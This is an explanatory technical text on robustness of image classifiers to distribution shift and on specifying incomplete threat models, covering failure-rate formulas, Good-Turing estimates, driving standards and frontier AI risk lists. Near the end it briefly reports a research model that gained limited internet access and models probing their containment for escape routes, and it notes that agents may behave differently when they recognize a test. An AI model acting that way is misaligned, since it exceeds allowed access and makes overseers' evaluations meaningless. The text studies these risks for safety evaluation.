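Most of the adversarially trained networks in the 2020 study were trained against changes within norm balls. Robustness to a richer family of changes might have carried over better, and *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on this. Li, Wang and colleagues tested 706 robust models, including some trained on recoloring, spatial changes, the perceptual ball of Laidlaw and colleagues, or several attacks at once. The table shows results for CIFAR-10. The shifted data combine four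 natural test sets and 15 artificial corruptions, with the two groups weighted equally.

| Training | Accuracy, standard test | Accuracy, shifted data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 83.4 | 64.6 | −1.1 |
| Recoloring | 93.4 | 78.0 | 2.8 |
| Spatial | 86.2 | 66.8 | −1.6 |
| Perceptual (AlexNet distance) | 71.6 | 57.1 | 2.3 |
| L-infinity with variation regularization | 72.9 | 56.4 | 0.5 |
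| Four attacks, average loss | 86.8 | 70.7 | 1.7 |
| Four attacks, worst loss | 84.0 | 68.1 | 1.8 |

Training on the perceptual ball, the broadest set in the table, gained 2.3 points of effective robustness. But the resulting network was so much less accurate on the standard test that it also did worse than the L-infinity network on the shifted data, at 57.1% compared with 64.6%. Training on four attacks did better than L-infinity training on both tests, although part of the difference may come from the larger network it used. The network trained only on recoloring did best on the shifted data, mostly because of its high standard accuracy. Widening the family therefore gained at most a few points on these shifts. These results average natural and artificial shifts together, and networks tend to do better on artificial changes similar to their training, so the gains on natural data alone could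 be even smaller.

Li, Wang and colleagues also measured how well networks withstand attacks on images from shifted data. On ImageNet, the shift lowered accuracy under L-infinity attack by 27 points on average. Training had made the networks stable under small changes to familiar kinds of photographs, but a natural shift changes the starting photograph, and the stability only partly carries over to the new one.

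Accuracy under attack on shifted data rose in a nearly straight line with accuracy under attack on standard data. By extending that line, Li, Wang and colleagues predicted that a network with perfect robustness on the standard test would be only 43% accurate under attack on shifted ImageNet data. For CIFAR-10, the prediction was 66% with L-infinity training and 71% with L2 training. For ImageNet pictures with artificial fog, a ten-point gain in standard robustness raised robustness on the foggy pictures by only about one point. The predictions extend the line far beyond the networks used to fit it, so they describe where the methods of 2023 were heading and don't limit what is possible.

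### When better accuracy is enough

If accuracy on shifted data follows standard accuracy so closely, a developer might do best to build a more accurate model and ignore robustness methods. The most accurate network in the 2020 study scored 88.3% on ImageNet and about 81% on ImageNetV2, a drop of about 7.5 points. Its effective robustness was only 1.1 points, but its ImageNetV2 score was still higher than the 76.1% that an ordinary ResNet-50 reached on the original test.

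*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how general this pattern is with more than 3,000 models. On a suitably transformed scale, standard accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a reproduction of CIFAR-10. On satellite images from later years, with accuracy measured on the worst-performing region, it explained 98.4%. Nearest-neighbor classifiers and other older methods fell on the same line as deep networks. Training longer or on more pictures from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

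The pattern did not hold on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for tumor detection whose test images come from a hospital that was not in the training data. Networks with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. A hospital that chose a network by its standard accuracy could have ended up with one at either end of that range.

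In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues found that on the same data, past a certain point, higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals went with lower accuracy on the new one. They retrained the last layer of existing networks many times, with different random starts and training lengths and with a method that pushes networks to use different features. They found similar trade-offs, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed these trade-offs partly because they compared finished networks of many designs instead of following each network through training.

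A small model shows how this can happen. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyze a classifier with one core feature, which always points to the right class apart from random noise, and one spurious feature, which usually does. Let m₁ and m₂ measure how cleanly each feature separates the two classes, and let w be the weight on the spurious feature relative to the core. The classifier's accuracy is

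$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1\pm w\,m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+w^2m_2}}\right)$$

with a plus sign when the spurious feature agrees with the label and a minus sign when it misleads. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

With m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 4, a classifier that ignores the spurious feature (w = 0) is right 84.1% of the time on any data. With w = 0.5, accuracy is 98.3% when the spurious feature agrees with the label and 24.0% when it disagrees. If the feature agrees in 95% of the training data, the w = 0.5 classifier scores 94.6% on a standard test, ten points more than the w = 0 classifier. On shifted data where the feature agrees only half the time, it scores 61.1%, 23 points less than the w = 0 classifier.

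Adversarial training can make a model rely either less or more on spurious features. An L-infinity attack moves every feature by the same amount. In this example, the noise has variance 1, the core feature has an average value of 1, and the spurious feature has an average of 2. A shift of 0.5 therefore removes half of the core signal but only a quarter of the spurious one. This makes the spurious feature look more dependable than the core one, and training can increase its weight. If the core feature is stronger, the same attack favors the core. Wang, Pan and Wang find that L-infinity changes can also help when the spurious feature agrees with the label only moderately often. That might explain why the effects of adversarial training varied so much across natural tests. But their experiments use only synthetic data, and they note that a feature's separability is hard to measure in real images.

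### Sampling the world

Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only approach Taori and colleagues found that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains on ImageNetV2 were uneven and at most about two points. A network trained on 300 million pictures from Google had an effective robustness of −0.23. On ImageNet-R, some networks trained with extra data gained up to 29.1 points, more than any adversarially trained network.

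The number of pictures alone does not explain these gains. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. Pretraining on ten times as much labeled data, selected in the same way as ImageNet, lowered the error on renditions by about one percentage point. Pretraining a larger network on about a billion Instagram pictures lowered that error from 57.5% to 24.2%. Instagram contains many renditions, which ImageNet's collectors had excluded.

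CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions from the web, was far more accurate on several variants of ImageNet than other models with the same standard accuracy. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes this robustness mainly to the kinds of pictures in CLIP's training data. The paper ruled out the size of the training set, the use of language and the training objective as explanations for most of the gain, but found that switching the training data from captioned ImageNet pictures to a broader collection of Flickr photographs changed robustness substantially.

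A large sample, like the photographs used to learn a perturbation set, includes variation that nobody has described. Suppose one photograph in a million shows a street sign half covered by a fallen branch. ImageNet, with about a million training pictures, would contain about one example, and a collection of a billion would contain about a thousand. This coverage is looser than S(x) ⊇ N(x) because the sample contains different scenes rather than variants of one scene, so the network still has to learn from a thousand unrelated pictures that a branch doesn't change what a sign means.

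The Instagram result is also harder to interpret because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, they cannot tell whether renditions are a shift for that network without examining its training pictures. If it trained on many cartoons of dogs, recognizing another one is ordinary generalization. This hardly matters to a developer, since the network works either way, but it makes the 33-point improvement weak evidence of how the network would handle a kind of picture it had never seen.

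### The edge of the data

In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) adapted CLIP to new tasks, where it often did extremely well on standard test pictures. But even a mild version of a shift that was rare in CLIP's pretraining data caused a larger drop in performance than in networks trained from scratch. CLIP's features were still useful, since further training on that shift made it much more robust in general, but it needed those examples first.

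Accuracy can fall sharply as a change gets stronger. In another experiment, they trained networks on clean handwritten digits and digits with slight noise, then tested them on stronger noise. Among ResNet-50 networks with ordinary training, the best ones at a noise level of 0.32 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) were 97.4% accurate. Their accuracy fell to 84.0% at 0.40 and 54.8% at 0.48. A developer who had tested only up to 0.32 would have had no warning of this drop. Handwritten digits with artificial noise are very different from web photographs, but Li, Hong and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small color pictures altered to imitate low light.

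So a large dataset, like a learned perturbation set, covers a limited range of variation. It also gives common conditions more weight in training than rare ones. A designer with a fog filter, however, can add dense fog to every training picture, including pictures of things that nobody has photographed in fog. Constructed changes are therefore a useful supplement for rare conditions that someone can name, even if broad data improve robustness more under other conditions.

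### How well the 2020 conclusions hold up

The most recent evidence on real networks separates robustness to attacks from robustness to natural variation even further. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) adapted a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million pictures to new tasks in seven different ways, producing 231 models. On pictures of everyday objects, standard accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under a very weak L-infinity attack (radius 1/255) rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%. When they trained the model on one style of picture and tested it on others, such as sketches, accuracy on the new styles rose along with standard accuracy, without a similar decline. They conclude that different mechanisms drive the two kinds of robustness.

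None of those models was adversarially trained, so the study can't show whether such training helps with natural shifts. But it suggests that a developer who measures only one kind of robustness will learn little about the other. That agrees with the near-zero correlation from 2020 between Lp robustness and ImageNetV2, which still looks right for shifts that change the content of the scene. The wider families in *OODRobustBench* did not do much better.

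The broader claim that robustness methods offer little on real data was too strong. Randomly altering training pictures improved accuracy on renditions and real blur, and some forms of adversarial training also helped with renditions. CLIP's results suggest that closing the gap on real data depends on the choice of training data, at least for the shifts that its training pictures included. Taori and colleagues had expected this to take new algorithms, because a thousand times more data had barely narrowed the gap on ImageNetV2.

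Effective robustness is hard to apply to current multimodal models because they train on data far broader than ImageNet. The baseline β comes from models trained only on ImageNet, and using it assumes we know which test set resembles the training data. For a model trained on much of the web, ImageNet-R may resemble the training data as closely as ImageNet does. Most ImageNet-R pictures came from Flickr, so some may even be in the training data. Testing such a model fairly requires a kind of picture that its training data lacked, and finding one requires knowing what the data contained.

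## Specifying threat models for safety when the list is incomplete

Developers rarely know everything their training data contained or everything a system will encounter in use, but they still have to decide whether the system is safe enough to release. A guarantee that covers a list of changes only partly shows how safe the system is, because safety also depends on how often the system encounters something that isn't on the list and how badly it then performs.

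### Two sources of failure

Let q be the share of deployment cases that lie outside the specified set. If the system fails at a rate r_out on those cases and r_in on all others, its total failure rate is

$$F=q\,r_{\text{out}}+(1-q)\,r_{\text{in}}$$

The table works this out for some invented numbers.

| | Share outside | Failure rate outside | Failure rate inside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 30% | 0.1% | 0.70% |
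| Halve the rate inside | 2% | 30% | 0.05% | 0.65% |
| Halve the share outside | 1% | 30% | 0.1% | 0.40% |
| Halve the rate outside | 2% | 15% | 0.1% | 0.40% |

At the starting point, the 2% of cases outside the set produce 86% of the failures. Making the system perfect inside the set would lower the total failure rate only to 0.60%. Reducing either the share of cases outside the set or their failure rate helps far more. A developer might reduce that failure rate with training that transfers, or by letting the system refuse unfamiliar inputs.

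Widening the set may lower accuracy inside it, as Hou and Liu found when they enlarged the training radius. If widening halves the share outside the set, the error rate inside can rise from 0.1% to 0.40% before the total returns to 0.70%. If the rate inside rises to 1.1%, the total doubles to about 1.4%.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, use the same formula, written in terms of accuracy. They count a condition as "outside" if it has fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data. They call the result a ceiling on accuracy, but the formula is an identity, so it gives a ceiling only when combined with an upper limit on the model's accuracy in rare conditions. If r_out is unknown, the cautious choice is to assume that every outside case fails. The total failure rate in the example is then at most 2.1%, 21 times the rate inside the set.

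The formula also treats q as a property of the environment. That is reasonable for weather, but an attacker who finds the gap can send only cases outside the list. The failure rate on that attacker's inputs is then 30%, however small q was before.

### Proofs about a learned set

Tests check only a sample of the perturbations in a set, but a proof can cover all of them. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) tried to prove classifiers correct over perturbation sets that a generator had learned from examples.

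They join the generator to the classifier to form one network that turns a picture and a code z into a label. A verifier, a program that analyzes a whole region of inputs at once, then tries to prove that the label stays correct for every code with ‖z‖ ≤ δ. Generators usually end in a curved function that is hard to analyze exactly, so the verifier encloses the curve between straight lines. A proof for the enclosed region also holds for the real network. If the verifier finds an apparent error, it checks whether the real network makes it. If not, the verifier tightens the lines around that point and tries again.

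The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified pictures the verifier could certify within 20 minutes each. The classifiers had ordinary training.

| Learned change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

"Certified against shear" would therefore mean very little without the value of δ, since doubling δ from 0.1 to 0.2 removes almost all the certificates. The classifier doesn't necessarily fail on the other 96 digits, because the verifier may have run out of time.

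The value of δ is also hard to interpret, because it is a multiple of the spread that the generator expects for each picture rather than an angle. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark based on the same problem, which *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) kept in its regular track. The benchmark's networks take 792 numbers as input. A digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, which leaves eight numbers for the code. If codes follow the normal distribution that this kind of generator assumes, fewer than one random code in 2,000 has all eight values within 0.5 of the center. So even the largest δ in the table would probably cover only a small part of the shear that the generator can produce.

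Another gap is that the certificate applies only to the generator's exact outputs, so a real slanted digit that lies slightly off the learned set has no guarantee. Wu and colleagues say the guarantee is only as good as the generator, and they want people to inspect what it produces. When a proof fails, the verifier helps by returning an image that the classifier gets wrong, so a person can see whether the classifier misread a reasonable digit or the generator produced an unreadable one.

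Proofs can also reveal differences that ordinary testing misses. Two classifiers in the study scored almost the same on generated slanted digits, at 78.7% and 79.5%, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier certified 37.0% of pictures for one and 73.8% for the other. A third classifier reached 86.6%, helped greatly by training on the generator's outputs, which required knowing the type of change in advance.

### Shifts in the data

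A threat model can also describe changes in how often different cases occur, with no change to any individual input. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. In the paper's simulation, doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones, so the order itself is evidence of disease. If another hospital tests more or fewer people, the presence or absence of an order gives different evidence about whether a patient is sick.

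They express the change as a number δ added to the log-odds of a test. With δ between −2 and 2, the testing rate can range from 27% to 95% for sick patients and from 5% to 73% for healthy ones. The parametric robustness set contains all the data distributions that such values of δ produce. The developer then looks for the distribution with the highest expected loss,

$$\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\lambda}\mathbb{E}_\delta[L]$$

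where λ limits the size of the shift. If δ can differ without limit between sick and healthy patients, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Nobody expects such a hospital, so the result is useful only with a sensible λ.

The method needs no data from the new hospital. One could reweight the existing patients to imitate a different testing rate, but a few patients may then get enormous weights and make the estimate unreliable. Thams and colleagues approximate the loss near δ = 0 with a quadratic:

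$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[L]\approx\mathbb{E}[L]+\delta^{\top}g+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

For a uniform change in testing, g measures how strongly the model's loss is associated with being tested, among patients with the same disease status. If the model does worse on tested patients, more testing raises the average loss. H captures the curvature. An efficient algorithm can find the largest value of this quadratic within the limit, even with many parameters.

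They tried the method on a classifier that guessed the gender of computer-generated faces. The shift had 31 parameters, which controlled how often features such as baldness or lipstick occurred in different groups. With λ = 2, the worst shift they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In a typical run, it was more damaging than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. With λ = 8, the average drop was 23%.

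Users can monitor the conditions of this kind of specification. A hospital, for example, knows its testing rates and can stop relying on the guarantee when those rates leave the stated range. But the method assumes that everything else stays the same. In the face example, features may become more or less common, but a face with given features must look the way it did before, so the set doesn't cover a new camera. Thams and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if the specified shifts leave out important real changes, because the calculated worst-case loss will then be too low.

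### Estimating what is missing

A developer can estimate q by counting the cases that the specification doesn't cover, if they can draw random cases from actual use and reviewers can recognize the uncovered ones. If they check n cases and find none uncovered, the 95% limit is, as with the held-out attacks, the share q that would still give such a clean result 5% of the time. For large n, this is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 3,000 covered cases in a row, the developer can say with 95% confidence that q is below 0.1%. After 150, they can say only that q is below 2%, the share in the invented example.

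The rule of three requires a list finalized before sampling began. In practice, reviewers find a few unexpected cases and add them to the list, which then covers the whole sample by construction. Applying the rule to the same cases would give a limit that is far too low. The developer needs either a fresh sample or a method that allows for discoveries.

In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Turing, for estimating the chance that the next case is of a new kind. If s kinds appear exactly once among n cases, the estimate is s/n. For example, if reviewers sort 1,000 road pictures by their main condition and 15 conditions appear only once, the estimated chance that the next picture shows a new condition is 1.5%.

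The estimate works because rare kinds are about as likely to appear next as they were to appear once. A kind with probability p is absent from n cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected chance U of seeing something new. The chance that it appears exactly once is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n and adding up all the kinds gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{s}{n}\Big]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}\;\ge\;\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n=\mathbb{E}[U]$$

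The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, which is the safer direction. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend it for deciding when to release software. But it is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the mean estimate was 29.3% and the mean true value was 27.7%, yet a developer relying on a single sample would have understated the risk 47% of the time.

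A safety claim therefore needs a margin. An appendix to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that holds for every distribution. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is off by no more than

$$\frac1n+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

At 95% confidence, the margin is about 16 percentage points with 1,000 pictures, which makes the 1.5% nearly useless as a guarantee. With 100,000 pictures, the margin shrinks to 1.6 points.

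Developers also tend to look at the results while testing continues and stop when they look good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence limit. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this problem for AI agents, whose failures might include leaking a password-like key or deleting a database. Their method is based on an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value u. Each test multiplies the gambler's wealth by

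$$1+\lambda\,(u-N)$$

where N is 1 if the test reveals a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the true chance is u or higher, the bets lose money on average or at best break even, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore good evidence that the chance is below u, whenever the developer happens to look.

With λ = 1 and u = 1%, the wealth grows by 1% in every uneventful test and passes 20 dollars after 302 tests, almost exactly the number the rule of three suggests. The full method averages over different bet sizes and starting times, because the chance of a new failure falls as the list of known ones grows. On records of real coding sessions, this method gave tighter limits than a version of Good's estimate that corrects for repeated looks.

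All these methods depend on what counts as a new kind. Pal and colleagues show this with motion data from wearable sensors. Sorting the data by activity alone gave 14 conditions. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of data in rarely observed conditions rose as the number of conditions grew. With still finer distinctions, about 95% of another dataset fell into conditions with fewer than five examples. They found the same 95% when they sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis, and took the match as evidence of a general pattern. This evidence is weak because sorting a small dataset more finely can push the share almost arbitrarily high. Their calculations also use observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to conditions that never occurred, so the figures cover only conditions that were observed at least once.

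It also matters who does the sampling. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas contrast ordinary users with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software random inputs. A fuzzer's results measure how often it finds new defects, which may have little to do with how often users will. Similarly, a team of experts who try to break a model may find important failures, but they can't estimate q from how often they succeed.

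All these calculations assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample, which is their most serious weakness. Three thousand pictures taken in summer may give an excellent limit for summer but none for January. Li, Hays and colleagues extend their method to deployment tasks that differ from the test tasks, but only if the developer knows how they differ.

Fixing a defect can change the distribution. Suppose 500 of 1,000 test users encounter the same crash when they sign in, and nobody reports anything else. No defect appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. After the developer fixes the crash, those users might all reach a page with a second defect that the crash had hidden. The estimate would then be wrong for the new version, even though it was correct for the old one. Retraining a model after each failure creates the same problem, so the developer needs a new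 sample after each update.

### Unknown scenarios in automated driving

The car industry has a standard, ISO 21448, that allows for an incomplete list of scenarios. It deals with hazards that arise when a system works as its designers intended, but the design isn't good enough for the situation. As *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains, the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to leave as few unknown hazardous scenarios as possible. It also uses an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work, such as city streets in dry weather.

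According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers have to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The standard covers the probability and severity of scenarios as well as their number, much as the failure formula depends on how often outside cases occur and not on how many kinds exist. In the process described in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), developers specify the domain, analyze its hazards, test the known unsafe scenarios, search for unknown ones, and then judge the remaining risk. After release, they feed new problems back into the process.

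In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) doubt that a search before release can find enough of the unknown scenarios. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 different hazards, each of which a car encounters once in 100 million miles on average. After 100 million miles of data collection, each hazard has a 37% chance of never having occurred, so about 370 remain unknown. Although each is rare, together they occur about once every 270,000 miles, so a large fleet would encounter several a day.

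Good's estimate would detect this problem, since about 370 other hazards would have occurred exactly once. It would show how often new hazards will appear but not what they will be. Koopman and Wagner therefore propose releasing a car when a reasonable amount of testing and careful engineering give reason to expect that it is safe, and then using operating data to reduce the uncertainty. This requires the company to investigate near misses instead of waiting for crashes. They also warn against using the prospect of later updates to justify lower standards before release.

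Waymo's driverless cars are a recent example. According to Fortune's article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), several of the cars entered a construction closure on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The cars kept running on city streets, so the response amounted to shrinking the operational design domain.

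The incidents alone don't show whether Waymo's list of scenarios included this kind of closure. A system can still handle a listed construction closure badly, and that failure belongs to r_in and calls for better engineering. If the closure wasn't listed, the developer should also ask why the search didn't find it.

The same article describes evidence that doesn't depend on the list. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Such a figure measures the total failure rate directly, including failures nobody anticipated, but is much less informative about very rare events. By the rule of three, a type of crash that never occurred in 270 million miles could still happen as often as once in 90 million miles. Both numbers apply only to the roads and software of the period studied.

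### Named and unnamed risks of frontier AI

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have a harder task, because a model may do almost anything that people can do with text and computers. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) combines a list with a search. It names four risks that companies must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons,
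- loss of human control over the model,
- cyberattacks, and
- harmful manipulation.

Companies that sign this part of the Code also agree to look for other large-scale risks and to run open-ended tests for unexpected behavior. After release, they have to monitor the model and report serious incidents.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a similar combination. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI has named escape from containment as a risk, and its strongest models continually test the containment for escape routes that nobody has described. A central system can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, whatever the reason for the order.

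A perturbation set lists causes, such as fog, whereas the Code lists outcomes, such as help with building a weapon. An outcome includes every route to it, even a prompt that nobody has thought of, so a list of outcomes can be nearly complete even if the tests for each outcome are not. For a language model, most of q may lie in unknown routes to familiar harms.

In other respects the comparison with images is weaker. Each picture has a correct label, and the designer of an image classifier can often tell whether fog changes it. But people disagree about the right response to many requests, and an agent that works for hours produces a long series of actions with no single correct version for comparison. An agent may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, which a photograph can't do. In that case its test sessions aren't a sample of its behavior in use, and neither the rule of three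 nor Good's estimate applies. Finally, the amounts of transfer measured in image experiments can't be used to estimate transfer in language models, although the logical point about unlisted cases still applies.

Unknown threats don't always dominate. In November 2026, CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. In the formula, q was small and r_in was large. Using invented figures again, an outside share of 0.1%, an outside failure rate of 30% and an inside failure rate of 1% give a total of about 1.03%. Halving the inside failure rate would nearly halve that total, while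 halving the outside share would hardly change it.

This makes sense for attackers, who have little reason to invent a new method while an old one still works. But it could change once defenders fix the known weaknesses. An agency can also count only the attacks that someone noticed. The frequency of an attack is also a poor guide to the damage it does. One successful attack of a new kind on a power grid could do more harm than thousands of familiar ones on small businesses. Developers therefore need to weight both terms by severity before deciding which one to work on.

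### What a specification should state

An incomplete specification can be useful if it describes its limits in a form that others can check. The table gives an invented example for a system that reads traffic signs.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | City streets, day and night, with visibility above 100 meters. Attackers may put stickers on signs but can't alter the camera or its software. |
| Evidence of completeness | Reviewers from outside the development team checked 30,000 pictures, drawn at random from cars in use over a full year. Six showed conditions outside the scope. |
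| Estimated remainder | About 0.02% of pictures, with a 95% upper limit of 0.04%. The estimate applies to the current software and the present cities. |
| Response to surprises | The car slows down when visibility drops or the system can't read a sign. Staff review each reported error within a day and can withdraw the cars from a type of road. Sampling starts again after each update or move to a new city. |

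The scope has to be specific enough for a reviewer to decide whether a given picture belongs to it. "Robust to weather" is too vague. The scope also has to include what attackers can do, since a random sample of ordinary driving contains no information about an attacker who hasn't yet appeared. The estimated remainder covers only natural variation, so the developer has to defend the limits on attackers by other means, such as locking down the camera's software.

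With these entries, a developer can put a limit on the total error rate. Suppose tests also show, with 95% confidence, that the system misreads at most 0.1% of signs within the scope. Even if it misreads every sign outside the scope, the total error rate is at most 0.14%. The confidence in this combined figure is at least 90%, because either of the two limits could be wrong. This is a weaker claim than "0.1% error", but it doesn't require the list to be complete.

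The planned response matters most where the estimate is least reliable. A sample of 30,000 pictures can easily miss a condition that occurs once in a million, but a fleet that reads ten million signs a day will encounter it about ten times a day. The specification should therefore cover who can stop the system, what they need to see before stopping it, and how the system behaves in the meantime.
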